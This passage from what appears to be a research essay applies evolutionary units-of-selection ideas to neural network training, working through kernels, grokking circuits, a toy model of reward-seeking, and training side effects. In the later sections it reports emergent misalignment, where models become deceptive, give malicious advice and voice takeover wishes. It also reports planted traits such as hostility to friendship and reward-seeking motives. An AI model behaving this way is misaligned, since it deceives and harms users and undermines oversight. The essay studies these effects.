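Philosophers have disputed the biological version too. In *Discussion: Screening-off and Visibility to Selection* (1997), Hitchcock argued that Brandon's reconstruction of Mayr and Gould's argument fails. One issue was whether screening off shows that biologists should explain reproductive success by differences in phenotype rather than in genes. Brandon maintained in *Reply to Hitchcock* (1997) that it does, and rejected two proposed counterexamples. He had also answered three criticisms from Sober in *Sober on Brandon on Screening-Off and the Levels of Selection*. Lloyd's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry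 lists screening off among several tests for identifying interactors and reports that none has won general acceptance.

### Same outputs, different next step

A more serious problem for training is that outputs may determine the loss, but they don't determine how the network will change in response to it. Suppose a model multiplies its input, *x*, by *u* and then by *v*. The output is always *x* whether *u* = *v* = 1 or *u* = 4 and *v* = 0.25, so the two versions behave alike on every input.

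Suppose the training example has *x* = 1 and a target of 2, with a loss of ½(*uv* − 2)². Both versions output 1, which is 1 below the target. A gradient step adds η*v* to *u* and η*u* to *v*, so for small steps the output rises by about η(*u*² + *v*²), where *u*² + *v*² is the tangent kernel for this example.

| | *u* = *v* = 1 | *u* = 4, *v* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Loss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
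| Kernel, *u*² + *v*² | 2 | 16.06 |
| Output after one step of size 0.01 | 1.02 | 1.16 |
| Output after one step of size 0.2 | 1.44 | 4.25 |
| Loss after one step of size 0.2 | 0.16 | 2.54 |

With the small step, the unequal version moves eight times as far as the equal one. With the large step, it overshoots and its loss increases fivefold, while the equal version's loss falls by more than two thirds. One could not predict these differences from the outputs before the step.

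Training does not remove the difference either. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021) gives a conservation law for networks that, like this one, only multiply and add. Here, the law keeps *u*² − *v*² constant during training with very small steps, whatever the loss. When both versions reach the target, their kernels are 4 and about 16.4. They again give the same output for every input, but would respond differently if the target changed again.

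Weight decay would gradually reduce the difference, but it also breaks the screening-off argument in another way, because it acts on the weights directly. If engineers write it into the objective as a penalty on *u*² + *v*², the two versions no longer have the same score.

Sager and colleagues found a similar effect in their trained networks. They retrained networks on subtraction after those networks had learned addition. The network that used fewer neurons needed 640 passes through the data, while the one that used nearly all of them needed 1,540, slightly more than a new network needed. When the researchers removed the nearly unused neurons from the kind of network that used fewer, its accuracy at addition stayed the same, but learning subtraction took 1,204 passes instead of 652. Neurons that barely affected the current behaviour had made a later one easier to learn. The benefit did not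 extend to multiplication, which none of the addition networks learned faster than a new network did.

Genomes can also differ in this way. The online essay *selection for selectability inductive biases in evolution* and the discussion beneath it describe mutations that leave an organism's traits unchanged but affect which traits later mutations can produce.

The same gap appears between survival and inheritance in the moths. A dark moth with two copies of the dark allele survives as well as one with a single copy. But if each mates with a pale moth, the moth with two copies has only dark offspring, while about half of the other's offspring are pale. Colour therefore screens off genes from survival, but not from the colours of the next generation. Svensson notes that selection can even act on a trait with no heritable basis, though this produces no evolution. In the kernel equation, this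 corresponds to a behaviour that the objective favours but no small change to the parameters can alter.

*Natural gradient* methods can reduce this difference because they measure distance by how much the model's predictions change, rather than its parameters. In the *uv* model, such a method would in effect divide each step by the kernel, so a small step would change both versions' outputs by the same amount. Whether the current outputs are enough to predict the next ones therefore depends partly on the optimiser. In a larger network, though, the parameters still limit which combinations of outputs a small step can change.

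It would also be wrong to conclude that only the individual parameters can fill the gap. If *f* is the output of the *uv* model for this example, *k* its kernel and *e* the output minus the target, then one step gives

new *f* = *f* − η*ek* + η²*e*²*f*

new *k* = *k* − 4η*ef* + η²*e*²*k*

Someone who knew *f* and *k* could predict the whole course of training on this example without knowing *u* or *v*. Outputs alone don't determine how the network will respond to training, but here one extra number, *k*, is enough. In a large network, the same approach would need the whole kernel, its rate of change, the rate at which that changes, and so on, so it is usually much simpler to keep the parameters in the description.

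### Parameters as the record, behaviours as interactors

One way to settle the question is to give parameters and behaviours different roles. Parameters are the record that preserves the results of training, and behaviours are the interactors, whose success determines how that record changes. Brandon made a similar distinction in biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he used "levels of selection" for the question about interactors and "units of selection" for the question about replicators.

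This division fits most of the evidence, since it allows outputs to determine the score while the parameters and the optimiser determine the response to it. But the parameters are only a record, not replicators in Hull's sense. Hull's replicators leave more or fewer copies depending on how well their interactors do, whereas training keeps overwriting one set of parameters.

In reinforcement learning, it makes more sense to treat the whole reply as the interactor than to treat behaviours such as warmth or praise as interactors. Hull's interactor meets its environment as a cohesive whole, and the scoring rule applies to the whole reply. Warmth and praise are properties of the reply, as speed is a property of a deer, and selection might be *for* them.

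GRPO comes closest to biological selection because it scores each reply relative to other replies to the same problem, but the replies have no offspring. Pretraining fits less well, since the model writes no reply and is scored on the probabilities it gives to words that someone else wrote.

The division also leaves out what happens inside the network. If training makes replies warmer and more flattering, it may have strengthened one internal process that produces both, or two separate processes that share some weights. We can't tell which from the replies or the individual weights.

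## Are features or circuits a better unit?

Features and circuits are the obvious candidates for a unit between parameters and behaviours. They are larger than a single weight and more specific than a whole reply, so they might show whether training strengthened one process that produces both warmth and praise, or a separate process for each.

### How a gradient step strengthens a feature

In *What are Neural Networks made of?*, Schaub (2019) proposed that gradient steps select features. A feature affects the output through paths of weights. By the chain rule, the gradient for each weight on a path depends on the output error and the other weights on that path. If a feature is active on inputs where the output should be higher, a gradient step strengthens the paths from that feature to the output.

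Schaub compared this to genetic programming, in which a computer scores a population of small programs, keeps the better ones and combines them in random pairs. In a neural network, the random starting weights supply many weak features. Training strengthens the useful ones, which higher layers then combine into new features. BERT, a language model from 2018, would have more than 8 million candidate features per layer if every neuron counted as one. Schaub argued for the comparison but did not test it.

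Gradient descent can leave one of two equally useful features much stronger than the other only because it started stronger. Suppose two features are both equal to 1 whenever the output should be 1, so they are equally useful. Each reaches the output through two weights, and the strength of a path is their product. The first path has weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and the second has 0.1 and 0.1, so their strengths are 0.25 and 0.01. Each small step raises all four weights by the same percentage. Training stops when the two strengths add up to 1, at about 0.96 and 0.04.

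### Memorising and generalising circuits

The best evidence for selection among circuits comes from *grokking*, where a network fits its training examples long before it answers new ones correctly. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to two circuits. One memorises the training answers and forms quickly. The other computes answers by a general method and forms slowly, but it is more *efficient*, meaning it needs smaller weights to produce equally large raw scores.

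Efficiency matters because weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. Once both circuits fit the training data, the network can give the same answers with smaller weights by relying more on the efficient circuit. The network then performs better on new examples.

Whether the less efficient circuit disappears can depend on how the penalty grows with a circuit's score. Suppose the generalising and memorising circuits contribute raw scores of *g* and *m*, which must add up to 3. If each circuit has one layer of weights, its penalty grows with the square of its score. With penalties of *g*² and 2*m*², the total penalty is lowest when *g* = 2 and *m* = 1. If each circuit multiplies two layers of weights, its penalty grows only in proportion to its score. With penalties of *g* and 2*m*, the total is lowest when *g* = 3 and *m* = 0. Varma and colleagues likewise showed that a simplified network can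 end with a mixture or with one circuit alone.

They also made predictions that no one had tested. A memorising circuit needs larger weights for each example added to the training set, while a generalising circuit does not, so memorising should be more efficient below some critical number of examples. The researchers took small transformers that had learned to add modulo 113 and trained them further on a subset of the same data. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on new examples fell from 100% to nearly zero, and the size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay. At least six of 200 other runs near the critical size ended with middling accuracy, which is what a mixture of the two circuits would produce.

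This is a strong argument for circuits as a unit. Both circuits give the same answers on the training examples, so we can't predict from the scored behaviour which one will grow. A list of weights contains the information, but nobody reading it would have guessed that removing data could undo generalisation. But the account is incomplete, because grokking also happens without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has some other tendency with a similar effect.

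### What later experiments changed

How quickly a model can learn a solution matters as well as how efficient the solution is. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) measured how long small transformers took to learn modular division, and how long they took to memorise an equal amount of data with random answers. According to a curve fitted to the results, memorising took about 37 passes through the data when the answers filled 10% of a model's estimated capacity, and about 1,030 when they filled 40%. Larger models therefore memorised faster, because the same data filled less of their capacity. Some smaller models could have memorised everything but generalised immediately, because generalising was quicker for them. Grokking began at roughly the size where memorising became faster than generalising, though the match was not exact. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*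 (2026) examines how long the switch from memorising to generalising takes.

The starting weights can also determine which circuit forms. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, found this in simplified transformers that could solve a task with any of several circuits. The boundaries between the outcomes were sharp.

Musat and colleagues also proved a result that supports a middle level. For tasks that involve finding and copying patterns in the input, they described training with a handful of coordinates, each standing for one elementary operation in one component, such as attending to the previous position. A network that starts in the space these coordinates describe stays there during training, so the coordinates alone are enough to predict how it trains. The experiments suggest that networks starting elsewhere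 move into this space, but the proof doesn't show this.

Other results fit less well with two separate, competing circuits. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined language models that had memorised wrong answers in their training data, and found that the circuits for generalising appeared to be subsets of those for memorising. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that models follow the same reasoning paths before and after grokking, which only brings memorised facts into existing circuits. However, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found different subcircuits for memorising and generalising in networks trained on random sequences. These differences may come from the tasks, since a network can add numbers without storing any sums but has to store facts to reason about them.

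### One circuit inside two strategies

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found competition and cooperation in the same network. They showed a two-layer transformer two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third character to label. One of the first two was always another example of the third. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network had two ways to succeed:

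- It could find the matching character in the sequence and copy its label. This is in-context learning.
- It could remember the right label from earlier training, then find that label in the sequence and copy it.

Swapping the two labels in test sequences showed which strategy the network was using. It first used the labels in the sequence and later switched to the ones it remembered. During the switch, attention heads in the first layer changed their function, but those in the second layer kept copying a label to the output in nearly the same way.

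The two strategies competed for the first layer, but the shared second layer also helped in-context learning to form. When Singh and colleagues used training data that only in-context learning could solve, progress stalled. When they supplied second-layer weights from a network that had ended up using remembered labels, in-context learning developed quickly. But it did not develop at all in networks that had already fully learned to use remembered labels.

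This makes it hard to say what training selected. The second-layer heads lasted, but they were part of first one strategy and then another. In-context learning grew partly because it shared a component with the strategy that later replaced it, so its own contribution to the score does not fully explain its growth.

### Patterns that cause their own selection

Researchers can analyse the circuits of a small network, but rarely everything that drives a large language model. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses a looser unit, the *cognitive pattern*, which is any computation inside an AI that influences its actions. The more the AI's actions would change without a pattern, the more influence the pattern has, and training selects a pattern by increasing its influence. In a robot, for example, one computation might trigger grabbing whenever rubbish is in view. If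 grabbing rubbish earns reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the circuits that carry out this computation.

The model predicts which patterns will grow by tracing what actions each pattern causes and how far those actions lead to the pattern having influence in the finished AI. It also accounts for "implicit priors", which are everything else that makes a pattern more or less likely, such as habits from pretraining or a tendency towards simple solutions. For example, an AI may never learn a trick that would earn high reward because it never happened to try it.

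Several motives can lead to the same actions in training. Suppose a coding AI earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a reward model. It would write the same high-scoring code if it wanted reward for its own sake, if it wanted some later result that depended on scoring well now, or if it had several narrower drives, such as passing tests. An AI that wanted only to write correct code would score lower than an AI with any of these motives if some tests were wrong. A 2026 clarification of the model stresses that the differences between the high-scoring motives still matter, because they can lead to very different actions after training.

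If several motives produce identical behaviour, the scores cannot distinguish between them, so the prediction depends on the priors, which are hard to measure. It is also unclear whether the unit is a circuit. A cognitive pattern is a computation, but the author treats a "motivation" as a summary of how the AI responds to its inputs, and does not claim that the network has a separate part for it. A pattern can also grow because it shares parameters with something useful, rather than because of the behaviour it causes. For example, praise can grow because it shares parameters with warmth.

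Readers of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* pointed out that the model leaves out reflection, and the author agrees that an AI's own deliberation might turn out to be the main influence on its motives. The author also acknowledges that the model simplifies how motives arise and says little about AIs that keep learning, or influence one another, after release. Another acknowledged omission, in the basic version, is the further selection that occurs when developers test an AI and retrain it if they dislike the results.

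### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* puts part of this argument into equations. It divides an AI's attempts at a task into those in which the AI reasons about how to get reward and those in which it doesn't. If *p* is the share of attempts with such reasoning, then

expected reward = *p* × reward-seeking skill + (1 − *p*) × local skill

Each skill is the average reward for that kind of attempt. The second is called "local" because it consists of habits that may work in only one environment (one type of training task).

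Training can change *p* and both skills. All three lie between 0 and 1, so the model tracks their log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) in the case of *p*. Write *r* for the reward-seeking skill and *l* for the local skill. If all three learn at the same basic rate, gradient steps change their log-odds in proportion to:

- *p*(1 − *p*)(*r* − *l*) for the share of reward-seeking attempts
- *pr*(1 − *r*) for the reward-seeking skill
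- (1 − *p*)*l*(1 − *l*) for the local skill

Suppose 1% of attempts are reward-seeking (*p* = 0.01) and get an average reward of *r* = 0.8, while the others get *l* = 0.4. The expected reward is only 0.404 because reward-seeking attempts are so rare. With a step size of 1, the first step raises the log-odds of reward-seeking by 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.4 ≈ 0.004, which takes *p* from 1% to 1.004%.

If the skills never changed, *p* would take about 270 steps to reach 50%, and about 130 of those would be spent getting from 1% to 2%. By contrast, a strain of bacteria that started at 1% and left twice as many descendants as its rivals would double its odds every generation and pass 50% in the seventh. Steps and generations aren't comparable units, but the pattern of growth differs because a rare strain keeps its full advantage in each generation, while a rare way of reasoning seldom appears in the attempts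 scored during training.

But the skills change during training. Almost all the attempts train the local skill, which reaches 0.8 in about eight steps. By then *p* has risen only to 1.02%, and reward-seeking has lost almost all its advantage. If the local skill keeps improving, reward-seeking slowly declines. A pattern can therefore have a large advantage at the start of training and still never become common.

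Adding environments can reverse this result. Suppose that any change in the frequency or skill of reward-seeking in one environment carries over at half its size to every other environment, while local skills don't transfer. With *n* identical environments, the model then learns reward-seeking 1 + 0.5(*n* − 1) times as fast as it would with one, and learns local skills at the same rate as before.

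| Environments | Speed of reward-seeking | What happens to its share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Peaks at 1.02% after 9 steps |
| 11 | 6 | Peaks at 1.11% after 9 steps |
| 101 | 51 | Passes 50% after 11 steps |

This result comes from the assumption about transfer. If local skills transferred equally well, everything would speed up by the same factor and reward-seeking would still peak at about 1%. *Physics of RL* simulates environments that differ from one another. In these simulations, reward-seeking again became more likely as the number of environments grew, provided it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills. The rarer it was at the start, the more environments it needed.

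The equations would apply to any general habit that helps in many tasks, such as checking one's work, as well as to reward-seeking. They assume that every attempt is either local or reward-seeking, and that improving the local skill does nothing for the reward-seeking skill, which the author calls "probably pretty unrealistic". The author proposes testing the equations on small language models in which researchers can set the skills and measure the transfer. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* makes the related point that what a model learns can depend on the strategies it happens to try first.

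### How parts come to be selected together

A useful circuit may consist of parts that do very little on their own. *Fruit of Preterition* explains how selection could act on such parts as a group. In a population of effective size *N*, chance outweighs any difference in fitness smaller than about 1/*N*. If *N* is 10,000, that threshold is about 0.0001, so selection can't reliably favour a chemical pathway that improves fitness by 0.00005. But if 50 such pathways all work through one central process, a change to that process could affect fitness by 0.0025, well above the threshold. The pathways lose some independent control, but selection can improve them together more easily. The essay calls this group a "coalition of the invisible" and argues that further selection makes the coalition harder to break up.

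A coalition can also become a new unit of selection, but only if its members exclude outsiders, suppress cheating and competition among themselves, and reproduce together. The essay presents this as one way individual organisms could have arisen from groups of simpler replicators. The hope is to apply the idea to circuits in language models, but the essay leaves the mathematics for later.

The first half of the argument has a rough counterpart in gradient descent. Training on small batches makes each weight's measured slope noisy. If the true slope is 0.001 and the noise in each step is 0.1, the accumulated signal takes about 10,000 steps to match the accumulated noise. If one shared weight scales the effects of 100 parts, each with that slope and noise, its slope is 0.1. Its noise is 1 if the parts' noise is independent, so about 100 steps are enough. But the same batch affects all the parts,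 so their noise may rise and fall together. If it does so completely, the shared weight's noise is 10 and it also needs about 10,000 steps.

Gradient descent also makes each part's learning depend on the others in a simpler way. When a circuit's output is the product of its parts' strengths, the slope of the output with respect to one part is the product of the other parts' strengths. If three parts each have strength 0.1, the slope for each is 0.01. If two of them were at 1, the slope for the third would be 1. Singh and colleagues' experiment fits this, since supplying a working second layer let the first layer learn quickly. The second half of the biological argument lacks such support. Parts of a network don't reproduce, and nobody has shown that circuits suppress competition among their own parts.

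### More than one list of features

Features lack the natural boundaries that usually let biologists agree on where one deer ends and another begins. A network that represents warmth and praise as two directions could also be described using the sum and difference of those directions, which we might call friendliness and restraint. If warmth is 2 and praise is 1, then friendliness is 1.5 and restraint is 0.5, because 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

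The choice of feature list affects what training appears to favour. In the earlier example, direct selection was 1 for warmth and −0.3 for praise. On the new list, it is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for friendliness and 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 for restraint. Only the first list contains a penalised feature, yet both predict the same change in the network. To say that training selected against a praise feature, we need a reason to prefer the first list. One good reason would be that later parts of the network use praise separately from warmth.

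Circuits are easier to test, because researchers can remove or replace them, but their boundaries also depend on the method. In the addition networks that Sager and colleagues trained in the standard way, the effective number of neurons in the first hidden layer is about 154 when calculated from outgoing weights, about 87 when the neurons' activity is also taken into account, and about 108 when based on how much removing each neuron changes the correct answer's score.

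Circuit boundaries also move during training. When those networks first fitted their training examples, almost every neuron in the layer took part about equally. By the time they could add new pairs, the effective share of neurons taking part had fallen to around 60%. If the circuit is the unit, it is unclear whether training selected one circuit and trimmed it or replaced it with a smaller one.

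Circuits are most useful as a unit when a network has two or more ways to produce the same outputs and researchers can strengthen or remove one without doing the same to the others. Memorising and generalising in modular addition come close to meeting this condition. For a trait such as flattery in a large model, researchers would first have to show that the proposed circuit still accounts for the behaviour when they draw its boundary differently.

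### Could a circuit spread at the model's expense?

*Selfish genetic elements*, such as the *t* allele in mice, are stretches of DNA that increase their own transmission even when this harms the organism. Others copy themselves to new places in the genome, and some are extra plant chromosomes that do nothing for the plant but still reach its seeds. These elements can spread because their transmission depends only partly on whether they help the organism survive and reproduce.

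Plain gradient descent has no such separate route. A small enough step never increases the loss, and neither does any single weight's part of that step, which lowers the loss by about the step size times the square of that weight's slope. These reductions add up, so the same is true of any set of weights, however someone draws a circuit's boundary. If a circuit's weights have slopes of 3 and 4 and the step size is 0.01, changing them lowers the loss by about 0.01 × (9 + 16) = 0.25.

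A circuit can still have harmful side effects, as when a shared weight increases both warmth and praise. But a small step moves the weight in that direction only if the added warmth lowers the loss more than the added praise raises it. The *t* allele can spread even though it harms the mice that carry it, because its advantage among sperm can outweigh that harm. Selfish elements also tend to do better in sexually reproducing species, where they can move into new lineages and leave the damage behind. A circuit in an ordinary training run stays in the same network, and its weights are trained on the same loss as all the others.

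The argument assumes that steps are small enough not to overshoot. It also assumes that the gradient comes from the whole objective, because a change that helps on one small batch can do harm overall. Finally, it assumes that the optimiser follows the current gradient, because one that averages in past gradients can keep moving a weight in a direction that no longer helps.

The loss must stay the same as well. When Varma and colleagues shrank the training set, they changed which circuit was more efficient, and the network lost an ability it had learned. The loss must also measure the harm in question. If users rate flattery highly, a circuit that produces flattery can grow and improve the objective while making the chatbot less useful.

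Finally, the guarantee is only that each step improves on the one before, so training can lower the loss at every step and still strengthen a circuit that prevents a better one from forming.

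## Where do links between behaviours come from, and can they be predicted?

The kernel equation predicts how far training on one behaviour will move another, but only if someone already knows the coupling between them. In real language models, researchers usually discover a link when training on one thing produces a behaviour that nobody trained. They then have to work out why the two behaviours are linked and whether anyone could have predicted the link.

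### Side effects that the objective did not score

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case. After GPT-5.1 launched, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies, and the habit grew in later models. "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per reply in Nerdy's replies as in all others. OpenAI traced this to the reward it had used to train the personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward tended to be higher for replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other replies to the same task.

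Training applied this reward only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. Parameters shared between the two contexts could produce this pattern. If training adds 0.7 to the raw score of "goblin" in every context, the word's probability roughly doubles wherever it is rare, whether it started at 0.2% or 0.002%.

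Developers also sometimes reuse a model's replies as fine-tuning data, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5. Fine-tuning on those replies directly trains a model to use those words. The spread during reinforcement learning is good evidence of a side effect, but the growth from one model to the next may have come from both that side effect and direct training on the words.

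In *emergent misalignment*, a more worrying case, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 after training models to answer coding requests with insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. They used 6,000 insecure examples, with 6,000 closely matched secure ones for comparison (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026, *Follow the Gradient*). The models trained on insecure code gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Marks and colleagues add that such models expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world.

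Models trained on the secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose. So fine-tuning on code, even insecure code, is not enough to explain the effect. Because the loss was computed only on the code, any link to threats or deception must come from the model and its earlier training.

Fine-tuning might erase earlier safety training and return a model to its pretraining habits, but this could explain only a small part of why misaligned models' harmlessness varies between questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared misaligned models' harmlessness scores on each question with those of the pretrained models they came from. The correlation averaged about 0.3.

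The size of the effect also depends on details that seem unimportant. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Changing the format in either direction reduced misalignment, by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few well-behaved examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once mostly because of the length of the replies. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

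*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight behaviours separately and reports that models with similar overall misalignment rates can differ greatly in which behaviours changed. In terms of the kernel equation, each training set has its own list of couplings, and two lists with the same average can have very different entries.

### Links made by training documents

In these cases the link already existed when researchers found it. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, created links on purpose, which let them test where such links can come from. They invented three characters, each with two traits:

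| Character | Trait trained later | Trait left untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Loves owls | Loves acacia trees |
| Quanquer | Is fascinated by quantum physics and computing | Wants to conquer humanity |
| Ducky | Explains science like a rubber duck | Urges people to give up their friends |

For each character, a language model wrote 1,000 documents describing both traits, such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and extracts from novels. Hahm and colleagues mixed these with an equal amount of ordinary web text and trained two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, to predict the next token, as in pretraining. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first trait. To test for the second trait, they sampled 100 replies to questions such as "what is your favourite tree?" and had another model judge them.

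The untrained trait appeared in 23% to 93% of replies, depending on the character and the model. For example, models that had learned only to explain science like a rubber duck began telling users to let their friendships go. The trait appeared in no replies from models that were trained on the documents without the further training, or given the further training without the documents.

To check that the link was specific, Hahm and colleagues trained the Qwen models, already trained on the documents, on similar but different traits, such as loving eagles or being fascinated by chemistry. The untrained trait then appeared in 0% to 10% of replies, compared with 49% to 93% after training on the original trait. Acaciawl's documents may have taught this specificity directly, because the instructions for writing them stated that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. Ducky's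 instructions contained no such rule, but the hostility to friendship still appeared in no more than 4% of replies after the model was trained to explain science like Mickey Mouse or a schoolteacher.

Links also formed chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents about new characters who shared the untrained trait and had a third one. The character added for Ducky discouraged friendships, as Ducky did, and recommended whisky as a birthday present for classmates. No document described both the rubber-duck style and the whisky recommendation. After fine-tuning on the style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of replies. The third trait appeared in 71% of replies for Quanquer and 100% for Acaciawl.

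Overlapping gradients do not guarantee a chain like this. If the gradients of three behaviours are (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), the first overlaps with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third don't overlap. A small step on the first behaviour would leave the third unchanged. Overlap between the first and third is certain only when the other two overlaps are strong. Overlap can be measured by the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the other two overlaps each have a cosine of 0.9, the first and third must have a cosine of at least 0.62. The chains therefore suggest either very strong links or something that all three behaviours depend on, such as a shared representation of a character.

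Two further tests support a shared representation. When a prompt told the model to love owls, with no fine-tuning, it named the acacia as its favourite tree in 56% of replies. The figures for Quanquer and Ducky were 47% and 45%, and all three were zero in a model that had not been trained on the documents. A prompt changes no parameters, so training on the documents must have connected the two traits in the network's computation before the later fine-tuning began.

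The other test used steering. At the best settings, adding the direction for the first trait to the activations produced the second trait in 60% to 90% of replies. Hahm and colleagues then removed the part of that direction that lay along the direction for the second trait. The second trait still appeared in 60% to 80% of replies, again at the best settings. They tried many settings with only ten replies each, so the exact figures mean little. But the results make it unlikely that the link is just an overlap between the two directions at the layer where the researchers intervened.

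Training the model against the unwanted trait before the final fine-tuning broke the links, cutting the trait's rate to 0% for all three characters, but the researchers had to know which trait to remove. They leave open how the links form and whether they would form as easily if the relevant documents were a tiny part of an enormous pretraining collection.

### What a persona explains

To explain such links in general, Marks and colleagues propose that training the Assistant on a reply to a prompt makes it more like the sort of character who would give that reply. Someone who slips security flaws into a program without saying so is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such programs should make other kinds of malicious behaviour more likely.

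This reasoning resembles Bayes' rule. Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious character would write a certain insecure program half the time, and a decent one would write it 1% of the time. One such program raises the probability of malice to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user asked for insecure code, both characters would write it equally often and the probability would stay at 1%. That would explain why the educational version of the data did no harm. The example shows which way the model should move if this account is right, though gradient descent does not literally carry out the calculation.

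A persona is compatible with shared gradients and may be the reason for them. If some parameters control how strongly the model represents a malicious character, and both insecure code and threats depend on that representation, then those parameters contribute to the gradients of both behaviours. The kernel equation gives the size of the resulting side effect but doesn't explain why we should expect these two behaviours, out of thousands, to overlap. On the persona account, we should expect the overlap because the same people tend to do both in the text the model learned from.

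There is some direct evidence that models work this way. Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o that found a "toxic persona" feature whose activity rose when the model became misaligned. Strengthening this feature made the model misbehave more, and weakening it made the model misbehave less. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened something the model had already learned.

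Ducky is harder to explain. When Hahm and colleagues reversed the setup and trained on the trait they had previously left untrained, training on love of acacias produced love of owls in 100% of replies, and training on the wish to conquer humanity produced the interest in quantum physics in 97%. But training on hostility to friendship never produced the rubber-duck style. The training replies may explain this, because they discouraged friendships in plain prose. In the persona account, such replies suggest a possessive character who is not Ducky. In the kernel equation, training on them directly makes plain prose more likely and the duck style less likely. Hahm and colleagues also suggest that the styles conflicted, but did not test this separately.

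Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is not a complete switch to an evil persona. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. Prompts closer to the data drew more evil replies after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil replies across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Distance made no difference when they instead prompted the model to be evil.

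They also found that misalignment does not always have the same internal direction. In one model, the directions from training on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the version trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

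These results are evidence against the idea that a single evil character takes over everywhere. They are weaker evidence against the version that Marks and colleagues defend, in which training can strengthen several characters, such as a malicious one and a sarcastic one, by different amounts. Their version is also harder to test, because a new pattern of behaviour can always be attributed to another character.

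Some links between behaviours have no obvious connection to character. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned. Nobody reading the numbers would infer a malicious author, so a persona based on meanings people can recognise does not explain this link.

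### Measuring a table of traits

If links between behaviours are overlaps between gradients, researchers could in principle measure them before training. They would choose traits, such as flattery, honesty and coding skill, define a numerical score for each, and compute a trait-by-trait kernel from the gradients of those scores.

When a score depends on the parameters only through the model's outputs, its kernel entries follow from the kernel of the outputs. If *g*ᵢ lists how fast trait *i* changes as each output increases, and *K* is the output kernel, the entry for traits *i* and *j* is

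*T*ᵢⱼ = *g*ᵢ*K**g*ⱼᵀ

The outputs of the two-parameter chatbot from earlier are its praise scores for two messages, one that mentions the user's own work twice and one that does not mention it. Its kernel is *K* = [[5, 1], [1, 1]]. One trait could be the average praise score, with *g* = (0.5, 0.5). Another could be favouritism, the extra praise for the message about the user's work, with *g* = (1, −1). The formula gives 2 for average praise with itself, 4 for favouritism with itself and 2 for the pair. Because the value for the pair is positive, training this model to praise more on average would also increase its favouritism.

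For a large model, the first difficulty is that a judge's verdict on a written reply has no gradient with respect to the parameters. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) replaced the verdict with a quantity that has one. For each test question, they wrote some answers that showed the behaviour and some that did not, and took the difference between the two groups' average log-probabilities.

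They used it to train a model that rewrites ordinary training examples. The model's reward for each example was how much the behaviour's score would rise if that example were given more weight in one step of fine-tuning. For plain gradient descent, this is the step size times the dot product of the gradients of the example's log-probability and the behaviour's score, so the reward is in effect an entry in the kernel. The method reliably produced ordinary-looking datasets that caused the chosen behaviour, so overlaps measured for one step can help create side effects that last through a whole fine-tuning run.

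Predicting existing side effects has been harder. Reddy and colleagues asked whether gradients reveal the link between insecure code and other harmful behaviour. They compared the gradients of harmful replies from two misaligned models with the gradients of the insecure and secure code examples. They measured this with the AUC, which here is the probability that a random insecure example overlaps more with the harmful replies than a random secure one does, so guessing would give 0.5.

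| Model | AUC before fine-tuning on insecure code | AUC afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

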